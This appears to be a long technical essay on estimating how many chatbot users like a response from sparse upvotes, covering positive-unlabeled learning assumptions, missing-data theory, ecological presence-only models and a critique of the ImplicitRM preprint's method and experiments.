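With A and B, farewells make up 50% of the responses and 71% of the votes, so the ratio is 0.7. The method would estimate that users like 70% of responses, including every farewell and 40% of plain answers. This estimate fits the votes perfectly but is wrong under both readings in the table. If voting varies between groups, each group needs its own universally liked response.

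A weaker condition, called irreducibility, requires in effect only that liking rates come arbitrarily close to 1. Garg and colleagues note that estimates can then converge arbitrarily slowly. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone (2022), in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, replace the assumption of certainty with "local knowledge", meaning that the analyst knows the probability at some points, whatever its value. A developer might learn from a survey, for example, that users like 90% of correct currency conversions. This would be more realistic for chatbots than assuming unanimous approval, since some users will find even a correct answer too long or too curt. If the best-liked responses please 90% of users and the developer assumes 100%, all the estimated liking rates will be 11% too high. This does not change the ranking within a group, but it can distort comparisons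 between groups if the size of the error differs between them.

### If votes rise with liking

He, Liu and colleagues (2018) assumed that people are more likely to label clear positives than borderline ones. They measured clarity by the "probabilistic gap", P(Y=1 | x) − P(Y=0 | x) = 2η(x) − 1, and assumed that the propensity rises with it. Kato and colleagues (2019) made a weaker assumption, invariance of order, which says that upvote rates and liking rates put responses in the same order. The alternative reading of A and B satisfies invariance of order but not the stronger assumption of He, Liu and colleagues, because B has the higher liking rate and the lower propensity.

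Either assumption would justify ranking responses with a reward model that predicts upvotes, but neither determines the liking rates themselves. For example, upvote rates of 0.008 for A and 0.02 for B could come from liking rates of 0.4 and 0.8 with propensities of 0.02 and 0.025, or from liking rates of 0.2 and 0.4 with propensities of 0.04 and 0.05. Both cases satisfy the condition of He and colleagues, and B has the higher liking rate in both, but most users like B only in the first. The condition does limit B's liking rate to at most 2.5 times A's, the ratio of their upvote rates. To classify responses as liked or disliked, Kato and colleagues need the overall share of positives from another source. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, instead assume that the propensity is a linear function of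 the liking rate and that the liking rate reaches 1 for some responses.

The assumption that people vote more readily for better responses seems natural, but it can fail because η(x) measures how many users like a response, not how much they like it. For example, 90% of users may find a plain answer satisfactory without wanting to vote, while only half like an answer with a charming farewell, but many of those upvote it. Votes alone cannot reveal this failure, because any pattern of upvote rates is consistent with a constant propensity to vote, under which ranking responses by upvote rate gives the same order as ranking them by η(x). A developer who adopts the assumption therefore rules out the original reading of A and B without evidence. Kumagai and colleagues warn that methods built on such restrictions deteriorate drastically when the restrictions fail.

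### If both rates follow logistic curves

Another approach restricts the shapes of the two functions instead of the relation between them. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. In the double logistic model,

η(x) = σ(β₀ + β·x) and e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ·x),

where β·x and γ·x are weighted sums of the features. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that if two such pairs of functions have the same product for every x, they are either the same pair or the same pair exchanged.

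The logarithm of a logistic curve shows why this is possible. It is almost a straight line where the curve is near zero and almost flat where the curve is near 1, with a bend between. The logarithm of the upvote rate is the sum of two such logarithms, so its slopes and bends determine both curves. But the sum is the same in either order, so it doesn't show which curve describes liking and which describes voting. If the two were swapped in the original reading, users would like 1% of plain answers and 5% of farewells, and would upvote 80% of the plain answers and 40% of the farewells they liked.

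Furmańczyk and colleagues decide which curve describes liking by assuming that its coefficients, including β₀, have the larger sum of absolute values. With rare votes this could easily give the wrong answer. If the features average zero, a typical propensity of 1% requires γ₀ to be about −4.6, while a typical liking rate of 60% requires β₀ to be only 0.4. Unless the features affect liking much more strongly than voting, the voting coefficients will have the larger sum, and the voting curve will be mistaken for the liking curve. A developer would do better to use the fact that few satisfied users vote. Gong and colleagues (2021) assumed that propensities are below one half. Liu and colleagues call this highly restrictive, but it is safe for chatbot upvotes.

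Rare votes cause a more serious problem, which knowing that few people vote does not solve. When e(x) is small, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential exp(γ₀ + γ·x), which has no bend. Since σ(t) = exp(t)·(1 − σ(t)),

η(x)·exp(γ₀ + γ·x) = (1 − η(x))·exp(γ₀ + β₀ + (γ + β)·x).

The right-hand side is also a logistic liking rate multiplied by an exponential propensity, but the liking rate is now 1 − η(x). The shares of users who like and dislike each response are swapped, yet the upvote rates are the same. For A and B, the swapped version has liking rates of 0.2 and 0.6 and propensities of 0.04 and 0.033, which reverses their order. If the propensities were exactly logistic, the upvote rates in the two versions would differ by only a few percent of their value. A slight error in the assumed shape of either the liking-rate or the propensity curve could outweigh that difference.

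Liu and colleagues prove the exact form of this result. Their "double exponential tilting model" assumes that the unlabelled positives and the unlabelled negatives each differ from the labelled positives by a factor exponential in the features, which amounts to a logistic liking rate and an exponential propensity. They show that the model is identifiable except that positives and negatives can be swapped, and they suggest choosing between the two solutions by assuming that positives are the minority. A chatbot developer may not know whether users like most responses. A satisfaction survey could distinguish the two solutions, since users like 60% of responses in the original and 40% in the mirror image, but only if both curves have the assumed shapes.

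Simulations by Furmańczyk and colleagues are more encouraging than this algebra. Their method did about as well when the true probabilities followed a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than a logistic one, as it did when the model was correct. But the propensity was constant in that comparison. In the artificial data with varying propensity, the propensity and the probability of being positive depended on the same weighted sum of features, so they rose together. Neither test covers a feature, such as a farewell, that makes users less likely to like a response but more likely to vote on it.

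### The dispute over presence-only data

Ecologists have argued for years about how much a curve's shape can reveal. Their presence-only data list where people have seen a species, along with the region's climate and terrain, but not where the species is known to be absent. An occupied site corresponds to a liked response, and a recorded sighting corresponds to an upvote.

Royle, Chandler and colleagues (2012), in *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data*, criticised Maxent, a widely used mapping program, for producing indices instead of probabilities of occurrence. They argued that presence-only data can supply these probabilities if sampling is random and the chance of detection is constant, contrary to what the program's users believed. On data from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, they found Maxent's predictions to be far below those of a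 logistic regression that also used the recorded absences.

The SCAR assumption is that the chance of detection is constant. Under it, the sightings determine the probability of occurrence up to a constant factor. Assuming a logistic curve determines that factor, because half of a logistic curve is not logistic. Hastie and Fithian (2013) criticised this step using a species whose true probability of occurrence is a logistic curve multiplied by a constant below 1. If the constant is one half, the sightings have the same distribution across habitats as those of a species that follows the full curve, so a method that assumes a logistic curve returns probabilities twice as high as the true ones, however many sightings it has.

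Defenders of an earlier version of the method, from Lele and Keim (2006), replied that its conditions are mild: the logarithm of the probability must not be linear in the features, and at least one feature must not be categorical. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone tested that version on functions from the defenders' own work that met these conditions, and found that its estimates were often poor. Stoudt's *A Statistical Investigation of Species Distribution Models* relates such disputes to the distinction in econometrics between parametric and non-parametric identifiability. The probability of occurrence is identifiable only in the parametric sense, meaning that the data determine it only if we assume it belongs to a particular family of curves.

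For chatbots, the critics have the stronger argument. No theory of human taste implies that liking follows a logistic curve in any particular set of features. A reward model is also usually a large neural network that learns its own features, so it can represent a logistic curve scaled down by half about as easily as the full curve, and assuming a logistic shape therefore rules out very little. The ecologists were also arguing about an easier problem, in which detection is constant. According to the R documentation for *maxlike*, the software that Royle and colleagues released, "bias is inevitable" if the same features affect both detection and occurrence. Warmth in a chatbot's reply is likely to be such a feature.

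### What a test of SCAR can detect

Under SCAR, labelled positives have the same distribution of features as all positives. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, turn this into a statistical test that requires the overall share of positives, π. They train a model to predict labels, then take the labelled examples and add the highest-scoring unlabelled ones until the set has the expected number of positives. They then repeatedly assign artificial labels at random within this set. The test rejects SCAR if the examples with real labels differ from the set more than those with artificial labels do in nearly all the draws.

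Teisseyre and colleagues recommend comparing the distributions one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On seven real datasets, with half of the positives labelled, this version of the test wrongly rejected SCAR no more often than the intended 5%. When labelling depended mildly on one feature, it detected the dependence in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. Setting π too high often caused false alarms.

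The test depends on the highest-scoring unlabelled examples being mostly positive. This is reasonable for recognising tumours or forged banknotes, where the features nearly determine the class, but people disagree about chatbot responses. With π = 0.6, the test would take all 500,000 farewells and 100,000 plain answers as the liked responses. Farewells make up 83% of that set but 71% of the votes, so the test would reject SCAR, which is correct under the original reading. But a constant propensity of 0.023, with liking rates of 0.34 for A and 0.86 for B, produces the same log and the same π. SCAR holds in that case, and the test would still reject it.

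No other test could separate these cases using only the votes and π. Without π, a constant propensity at or above the highest upvote rate fits any log. Even when π is known, the votes contradict SCAR only if some upvote rate exceeds the overall upvote rate divided by π, which would imply a liking rate above 1. In the example, that limit is 0.023 and the highest upvote rate is 0.020, so the votes do not contradict SCAR. Liu and colleagues' test does not need π, but it assumes their exponential model, so a rejection may mean only that the model has the wrong shape.

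Passing even an error-free test of SCAR would not establish SAR. Suppose lonely users vote for 5% of the responses they like and other users for 1%, and that lonely users make up the same share of satisfied users for every kind of response. The propensity is then constant across responses, so the votes look exactly as expected under SCAR. But SAR is false, because voting also depends on loneliness, which is not in the text. Teisseyre and colleagues acknowledge that SAR fails when labelling depends on unobserved variables, and that modelling is then impossible until those variables become available. The equation s(x) = η(x)·e(x) still holds, with e(x) averaged over lonely and other users, so a vote log would look the same whether or not such hidden influences exist. To detect them, a developer needs other data, such as repeated ratings by the same people or randomised requests for feedback.

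## When the choice to vote can be ignored

A developer who knew the average labelling propensity for every kind of response could correct the votes even if hidden influences, such as loneliness, affected voting. In practice, the developer has to estimate that average from users' general voting habits, an assumed formula or an earlier set of users. These estimates are wrong when the users who vote most readily also have unusual tastes.

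### Rubin's classes of missing data

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Two conditions are enough for likelihood methods, which look for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The first is that the data are *missing at random*, meaning that, given the observed values, the chance of the observed pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. An income survey meets this condition if it records age and people of the same age skip the income question equally often whatever they earn. The second is that the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate.

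Statisticians now distinguish three classes of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the data, missing at random if the gaps depend only on observed values, and missing not at random if the gaps also depend on the missing values. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that Rubin's 1976 paper did not use the first term and that later authors have defined the second in two different ways. When Rubin's conditions hold, the likelihood splits into a factor for the data and a factor for the gaps, and the analyst can work with the data factor alone, which is what "ignorable" originally meant. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may misread the word as meaning they can forget that any data are missing.

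Upvote data inherently fail Rubin's condition. The missing value is the user's opinion, Y, which the log records only when the user votes. Bekker and colleagues observe that only positives can receive labels, so labelling always depends on the class and all PU data are missing not at random. An analyst who ignored this and looked only at the recorded opinions would find that every one is a like and conclude that users like everything.

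Ignoring the choice to vote is easier to justify when users can vote both up and down. The simplest model in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes that within a topic, users are equally likely to leave feedback on good and bad interactions. The paper calls this a strong assumption and relaxes it in its preferred model. The assumption could hold when users can vote both ways, but not with upvotes alone, because disliked responses never get feedback.

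Bekker and colleagues therefore defined a parallel set of classes for labelling among positives only, including SCAR and SAR. The remaining class, *selected not at random*, covers labelling that depends on the real probability that an example is positive, even given its features. They admit this class is peculiar, because a labelled example is positive by definition. Their example is a web page that a reader finds moderately interesting, and so likes on some days but not others. How readily the reader labels it may depend on how much they like it.

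If the probability of liking a response is a function η(x) of the recorded features x, then fixing x also fixes η(x), so labelling that depends on η(x) is SAR. The third class differs from SAR only if the probability varies between exchanges with the same recorded text, because users differ or one user's mood changes. Let U be whatever unrecorded trait causes this variation. Users with trait u like the response with probability η(x,u), and vote for it with probability t(x,u) if they like it. For upvotes, labelling is ignorable if, among the users who like a response with features x, those who vote and those who don't are equally inclined to like such responses.

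### An average propensity always exists

Users with trait u upvote the response at a rate of η(x,u)·t(x,u). Averaging over the users who receive it gives

s(x) = E[η(x,U)·t(x,U) | x].

The labelling propensity e(x) is this average divided by η(x), so s(x) = η(x)·e(x) holds however much the users in a population differ. Weighting each vote by 1/e(x) still removes the bias, and the error bounds of Coudray and colleagues still apply if the logged exchanges are independent, because neither result uses information about individual users.

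Differences in how readily people vote do not refute SAR. The theorems need SAR to hold only as a claim about the population, where it is true by definition, even though it is false as a claim about each individual whenever a hidden trait affects voting.

The pooled propensity averages voting rates over the users who like a particular response, so it changes from one response to another as the set of satisfied users changes. It cannot be determined from how often people vote in general.

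### When frequent voters have different tastes

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance. Write t(x) for the voting rate averaged over everyone who receives the response, counting those who dislike it at the rate at which they would have voted had they liked it. Then

s(x) = η(x)·t(x) + Cov(η(x,U), t(x,U)),

with the covariance taken among users who receive responses with features x. Dividing by η(x) shows that the pooled propensity e(x) equals t(x) plus the covariance over η(x). The two agree only when the covariance is zero, as it is if labelling is ignorable.

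Suppose half of the users like a response with probability 0.9 and vote for 10% of what they like. The other half like it with probability 0.3 and vote for 1% of what they like. The upvote rate is

s = ½·0.9·0.1 + ½·0.3·0.01 = 0.0465.

The true liking rate is 0.6 and the average voting rate is 0.055. A developer could measure the average voting rate using responses that everybody likes, where it equals the upvote rate. Dividing this response's upvote rate of 0.0465 by 0.055 gives an estimated liking rate of 0.85. The right divisor is 0.0775, the average voting rate among users who like this response. It is higher than 0.055 because frequent voters make up half of all users but three-quarters of those who like this response. The estimate of 0.85 is the liking rate with each frequent voter counted ten times and everyone else counted once.

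The table compares this response with two others that the same users might receive.

| | Frequent voters like it more | Both groups like it equally | Rare voters like it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rate, frequent voters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Liking rate, rare voters | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Liking rate, all users | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Upvote rate | 0.0465 | 0.0440 | 0.0195 |
| Pooled propensity | 0.0775 | 0.0550 | 0.0325 |
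| Upvote rate divided by 0.055 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

A response that 80% of users like ranks below one that 60% like, and two equally popular responses get estimates of 0.85 and 0.35. Yet each user in this example is equally likely to upvote any response they like. The propensity varies only because different users like different responses.

Pooling voters weakens the assumptions that make propensities estimable from votes. The method of Bekker and colleagues requires a propensity that depends on fewer features than liking does. But a feature that doesn't affect anyone's readiness to vote will still change the pooled propensity if frequent and rare voters differ in how much they like it. Pooling also weakens assumptions about the propensity's shape, since an average of several logistic curves is generally not logistic.

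The estimate s/t exceeds the true liking rate by a proportion equal to the correlation between liking and voting, multiplied by the relative standard deviation (standard deviation divided by mean) of each. In the example this is 1 × 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%, so a true rate of 0.6 is estimated as 0.85. The error depends on how unevenly users vote, but not on how rare votes are overall. If one user in ten casts all the votes, the relative standard deviation of voting is 3. With the same relative spread in liking as in the example, a correlation of only 0.1 then inflates the estimate by 15%.

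Even an exact propensity can go out of date. Suppose the developer learns from a survey that the propensity is 0.0775, then launches the chatbot in a market where only one user in five is a frequent voter. The upvote rate falls to 0.0204 and the true liking rate to 0.42. Dividing the new upvote rate by the old propensity gives an estimated liking rate of only 0.26. A new policy can cause the same problem if its style attracts a different set of users.

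Recommender systems have a closely related problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning in Implicit Feedback from Data Missing-Not-At-Random Perspective* (2025) assumes that a click requires the system to have shown the item and the item to suit the user. It shows that propensity methods are biased when a hidden factor affects both conditions. For example, a user's financial status may influence which products the platform displays and which ones the user prefers. With a chatbot, the user has seen the response, so the decision to vote replaces the system's decision to show an item, but the algebra is the same. The paper adds a correction for hidden factors, which assumes that they do not dominate the observed ones.

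### Other routes to failure

Y records only whether a user's liking for a response passes some threshold, but votes can also depend on how much the user likes it. A response that delights some users and annoys the rest can therefore collect more votes than one that mildly pleases most people. That ranking is wrong for a developer who wants to satisfy as many users as possible, while one who cares about total enjoyment may welcome votes that reflect intensity. However, upvotes don't measure how strongly users dislike a response, because the count is the same whether the annoyed users were slightly bored or furious.

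Users may also know things that are missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the code ran, whether the restaurant was open, or how long the answer took to appear. Suppose a piece of code works on half of the users' machines, and the users it works for are more likely to be pleased and more likely to vote. Whether the code worked is then U in the covariance formula, and with the numbers above the estimate would again be 0.85 instead of 0.6. Developers can sometimes fix this by recording more information, for example whether the code produced an error, but a user's temperament is harder to record.

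Whether someone votes can depend on earlier votes. A user may upvote an answer because others have, and a user who upvoted a moment ago may see no need to upvote again. Seaman and colleagues note that when one case's missingness depends on another's, the cases are no longer independent, and a definition of missing at random that considers each case separately does not apply. SAR is such a definition. A developer can add the earlier votes to the features, since the log contains them.

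Expectations are harder to add. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. If chatbot users behave the same way, a good answer will get fewer upvotes from people who have come to expect good answers, and upvote rates could fall while the chatbot improves. People also change how they give feedback over time. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers trained a virtual dog by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. In one study, about 15% of training sessions followed a different feedback strategy in the second half than in the first. One participant described switching to occasional, random rewards once the dog was doing well.

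Finally, some votes are mistakes. If users who dislike a response upvote it with probability f(x), the upvote rate becomes

s(x) = η(x)·e(x) + (1 − η(x))·f(x),

and dividing by e(x) gives η + (1 − η)·f/e. Loftin and colleagues assume that a trainer misjudges an action with some probability ε before deciding whether to respond, which makes f/e equal to ε/(1 − ε). They estimated ε at 0.085 in their volunteer studies and 0.034 in a study on Amazon's crowdworking site. At the higher figure, a response that nobody likes would appear to have a liking rate of 9%, and one that 60% of users like would appear to have 64%. The order of responses survives as long as f/e is the same for all of them.

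Those trainers had only two seconds per action, and one reported hitting the wrong buttons, so chatbot users may well make fewer mistakes. But accidental taps matter more when deliberate votes are rare. If users accidentally upvote one disliked response in 2,000, the ratio f/e is 0.01 when satisfied users upvote 5% of the time and 0.25 when they upvote 0.2% of the time.

### How much a transcript can absorb

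There is good reason for optimism, because only the covariance that remains after fixing the features matters, and the features of a chatbot exchange are unusually rich. A transcript shows the user's vocabulary, expertise, patience and often mood. Lonely people may talk about being lonely, and people who write "thank you so much!!" probably press a heart more readily than most. If the text revealed enough about U to sort users perfectly into the frequent and rare voters of the example, labelling would be ignorable within each group, and a developer who knew each group's voting rate could recover the liking rate of 0.6.

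A survey taken shortly before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence supports this view. Pollsters asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend, and many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Staying away counted as a no, so the quantity to estimate was the share who would attend and vote yes. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) compares several estimates with the actual result of 0.885. Discarding incomplete answers gave 0.928. Assuming that the answers were missing at random gave 0.892, and adding a related question about secession as an extra feature improved this to 0.883. An earlier model with the more complex assumption that missingness was not ignorable did worse, giving 0.782.

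However, the pollsters had much better data than a vote log. About three-quarters of their 2,074 respondents answered both main questions, and some of the answers were "no". Upvotes cover perhaps one response in a hundred and record no dislikes.

Partial information about users also helps less than one might expect. Suppose a developer can use the text to sort users into frequent and rare voters with 90% accuracy, and knows the average voting rate of each sorted group. The covariance within each group is 36% of the original, but the overall estimate falls only from 0.85 to 0.75. Most of the remaining error comes from the group sorted as rare voters. One in ten of its members is really a frequent voter, and these members cast 77% of the group's votes, so the group's estimated liking rate is 0.62 instead of the true 0.36.

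Ignorability becomes more plausible as the propensity depends on more of the transcript, but to estimate the propensity separately from the liking rate, the developer has to leave some of the transcript out.

### Why the log cannot settle the question

Comparing how well models with and without ignorable labelling fit the data cannot show whether labelling is ignorable. Molenberghs and colleagues prove that, for missing data in general, every model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random, and both fit the observed data equally well.

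The proof takes only a few steps. Let r be the pattern of gaps, and factor a fitted model as

f(y_obs, y_mis, r) = f(y_obs | r) · f(r) · f(y_mis | y_obs, r).

The observed data constrain only the first two factors. The last factor, which describes the missing values of people with a given pattern of gaps, comes entirely from the model's assumptions and integrates to one in the likelihood of the observed data. The analyst can therefore replace it with f(y_mis | y_obs), which is the same for every pattern, without changing the fit. Molenberghs and colleagues show that this replacement is equivalent to assuming the data are missing at random. The argument also covers models in which a hidden trait affects both the outcomes and which of them are missing.

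With only upvotes, the missing-at-random counterpart fits the log perfectly, but it implies that everyone likes every kind of response that ever received a vote. This is because it gives silent users the same distribution of opinions as voters who saw the same text, and all of those voters liked what they saw.

The useful comparison is between models that allow users to dislike the response. An upvote rate of 0.0465 fits three such models: the two groups of the example, identical users with a liking rate of 0.6 and a propensity of 0.0775, and identical users with a liking rate of 0.85 and a propensity of 0.055. The share of people who like the response is the same in the first two models and higher in the third.

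A log that identifies users can rule out some of these models. In the example, half of the users would upvote responses of this kind 9% of the time and the other half 0.3% of the time, so a developer with enough votes per person could see that users differ. But the votes would not show whether the groups differ in how often they like the responses or in how often they upvote the ones they like. Both groups might like 90% of these responses, with the second upvoting only one in 300 of those it likes.

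Molenberghs and colleagues point out that statistical tests of whether data are missing at random depend on the alternative model being right, which the data cannot establish. The same difficulty arises for chatbot feedback that includes complaints. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* reports that in each topic, many combinations of quality, response rate to good answers and response rate to bad answers fit the counts equally well. In its simulations, models with only vague assumptions about the response rates missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points.

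### Reading silence as a signal

If people's choice to respond depends on the quality of what they see, their silence is also evidence, and some researchers have tried to use it. In the dog-training game of Loftin and colleagues, a rat appeared at one edge of the screen and the dog ran to one of four edges. Of 227 sessions in the two volunteer studies, 125 were reward-focused, meaning that the trainer responded to most correct actions and ignored most wrong ones. Another 93 were balanced, meaning that the trainer responded to most actions of both kinds. Six were punishment-focused and three had little feedback. Silence suggests that the dog was wrong if the trainer is reward-focused, and right if the trainer is punishment-focused. The mix of strategies depends on who the trainers are. These studies deliberately recruited dog trainers, and balanced feedback was much more common among crowdworkers.

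Loftin and colleagues built a learning algorithm that takes the trainer's strategy into account. With simulated reward-focused trainers in a grid world, it needed about 65 steps to identify the task when it assumed the right strategy and about 153 when it treated silence as uninformative. When it assumed a punishment-focused strategy, it failed in most runs. A second version estimated the strategy as it learned and needed about 69 steps. In a study with human trainers, this version learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence.

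Two features of the game made this possible, and upvotes lack both. Only one edge was correct each time, so a reward for running left also showed that the other three directions were wrong. The algorithm could then check how often the trainer stayed silent after known mistakes. A question to a chatbot has many good answers, and an upvote on one does not make the others bad. The trainers also responded often. In the simulations, a reward-focused trainer was about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one. If satisfied chatbot users vote 1% of the time, silence is only 1.01 times as likely after a disliked response as after a liked one. About 180 independent silences from chatbot users would provide as much evidence as one silence from the simulated trainer.

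Jeon and colleagues offer a more general way to interpret silence. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated. A person who could switch a robot off and does nothing has in effect preferred its current course to stopping. In their model, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have corrected it has given some evidence that a correction would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues caution that the designer may get an unstated set of options wrong.

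What upvotes imply about reward depends on the options the user is assumed to choose between. Suppose a vote stands for the response the user received, with reward r, and silence stands for the response the user expected, with reward r₀. The log-odds of a vote are then β·(r − r₀). With β = 1 and votes on 1% of responses, a typical response would have to fall 4.6 points short of expectations. A likelier explanation is that voting takes effort. Subtracting a term k for that effort gives log-odds of β·(r − r₀) − k. If r₀ and k are the same for every response, ranking responses by upvote rate is correct. If users with a low k also have distinctive tastes, willingness to vote covaries with preferences, and the ranking can be wrong.

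## Experiments that hide labels from existing datasets

Researchers cannot use a vote log to check whether a method has separated liking from voting, because the log does not record either one separately. They can instead start with a dataset in which every response already has a rating. They count high ratings as likes, turn some of the likes into simulated votes, hide the rest, and check how well a method recovers the ratings from the votes.

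### How ImplicitRM works

In *Implicit RM*, their preprint on copied answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run the most direct experiment of this kind on chatbot responses. They propose a method called ImplicitRM and list upvotes, clicks and copies among the data it could use.

The method divides exchanges into four groups, according to whether the user likes the response and whether the user is active, meaning they would upvote any response they liked. Only active users who like the response upvote it. Given the current estimates of the liking rate, η̂, and the labelling propensity, ê, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response without an upvote belongs to each group.

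| Group | Likes it | Active | Log shows | Probability if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | yes | yes | vote | 0 |
| Negative-active | no | yes | silence | (1 − η̂)·ê / (1 − η̂·ê) |
| Positive-passive | yes | no | silence | η̂·(1 − ê) / (1 − η̂·ê) |
| Negative-passive | no | no | silence | (1 − η̂)·(1 − ê) / (1 − η̂·ê) |

The preprint prints different numerators for the negative-active and positive-passive groups, apparently by mistake, since its probabilities do not add up to one.

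Two small neural networks produce the estimates, one for liking and one for voting. Training repeats three steps on successive batches of responses:

1. Compute η̂ and ê for each response, and from them the four group probabilities.
2. Holding those probabilities fixed, move η̂ toward the total probability of the two positive groups.
3. Move ê toward the total probability of the two active groups.

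The target for η̂ is the same as in SAR-EM, the earlier procedure of Bekker and colleagues. But SAR-EM limits the voting model to some of the features, and ImplicitRM does not.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the loss for the liking network is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss under full labels. The theorem requires the four group probabilities to be correct already. Since the method computes them from η̂ and ê, the condition amounts to having the right answer before training starts. Suppose instead that both estimates are wrong but their product equals the upvote rate s. Averaged over votes and silences, the target for η̂ is

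s + (1 − s)·η̂·(1 − ê)/(1 − η̂·ê) = η̂·ê + η̂·(1 − ê) = η̂.

The target equals the current estimate, so training leaves the wrong estimate where it is.

The losses are also symmetric, because swapping η̂ and ê swaps the positive-passive and negative-active groups and turns each network's loss into the other's. As with the double logistic model, the votes don't identify which function describes liking, and the appendix adds nothing that does. Both networks take their input from the same frozen language model, and both have hidden layers of 256 and 64 units and a single output.

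The starting values therefore matter a lot. Suppose we apply the updates to the plain answers (A) and warm farewells (B), keeping a separate pair of estimates for each kind and moving each estimate all the way to its target. Algebra shows that the ratio (1 − η̂)/(1 − ê) never changes, so the starting ratio and the upvote rate together determine the result.

| Starting η̂ and ê | Final η̂ for A | Final η̂ for B |
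|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| True liking rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |

All three starting points reproduce the votes exactly and put B above A. When the two starting values are equal, both networks end at the square root of the upvote rate. Real networks share parameters across responses and start from random weights, so they would not follow this path exactly, but the loss is still no lower for the true values than for others that reproduce the votes equally well.

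### The simulated votes

Wang, Yang and colleagues use three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses with helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, with responses that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues with harm severity rated from 0 to 3. They split each dataset's scores at the median to get a yes-or-no label, Y*. A "like" in these experiments is therefore an above-median score from GPT-4 or an annotator, or a low harm rating, rather than a user's reaction to an answer to their own question.

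The chance that a user acts depends on the true preference. Only the appendix gives the formula, 0.5^(1 − Y*), where Y* is the ground truth. If Y* is the yes-or-no label, users always act on responses they like and act half of the time on responses they dislike. The log doesn't record actions on disliked responses, so the 0.5 rate has no effect. The experimenters then hide or reveal votes at random until a chosen fraction α of the liked responses has a vote.

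Under this reading, every liked response has the same chance α of a vote, which is the SCAR assumption. The simulated data would then have no variation in propensity, although Wang, Yang and colleagues present such variation as one of the two problems that ImplicitRM solves. Their motivating example, in which users copy factual answers much more readily than casual conversation, would not occur in them.

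Y* in the formula could instead be the graded score. It cannot be the raw score, because a HelpSteer score of 4 would give a probability of 8. Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 would work, and would make people more likely to vote for responses they like more. Labelling might then not be ignorable, since the score could contain information that the text does not. But the effect would be mild. If the median is at the middle of the scale, the chance of voting for a liked response would range only from 0.71 to 1.

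The yes-or-no reading is much more likely. The appendix calls the split scores "ground-truth labels". The reported errors also imply a variance of about 0.25 for the PKU-SafeRLHF test labels, which is possible on a scale from 0 to 1 only if nearly all of them are 0 or 1.

### Results for ImplicitRM

The main measure is R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average for every response scores 0. The comparison includes a naive model, which counts missing feedback as dislike, and 14 other methods.

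| Dataset | Naive | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 (nnPU) | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 (SelectMix) | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 (LaGAM) | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets, but its lead over the best alternative is only 0.03 to 0.05. On each dataset, at least one other method has a lower mean absolute error. Its reported root-mean-square error on HelpSteer, 0.29, is inconsistent with its R² of 0.31. The other methods' figures on the same test set imply an error of about 0.39 for that R².

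ImplicitRM outperforms the naive model across language models and at every labelling rate tried. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raises R² from 0.48 to 0.75 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.61 to 0.81 with a 32-billion-parameter one. As the labelling rate α rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its lead on UltraFeedback shrinks from about 0.65 to 0.1, because fewer likes are left unrecorded. The lowest rate tried, one vote for every ten likes, is still far above what a chatbot developer could expect if users vote on one response in a hundred.

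R² is a questionable measure here. When propensity is constant, a naive model already ranks responses correctly, as Elkan and Noto showed, and its only systematic error is that its predictions are too small. R² penalises that error heavily. Suppose users like half of all responses, the text reveals exactly which half, and half of the liked responses get a vote. A perfect predictor of votes outputs 0.5 for liked responses and 0 for the others, so its R² for predicting likes is 0.5. Doubling its outputs would raise R² to 1, and taking their square root, which is where ImplicitRM ends up if its networks start out equal, would raise it to 0.83. A method can therefore score much higher than the naive model without having separated liking from voting.

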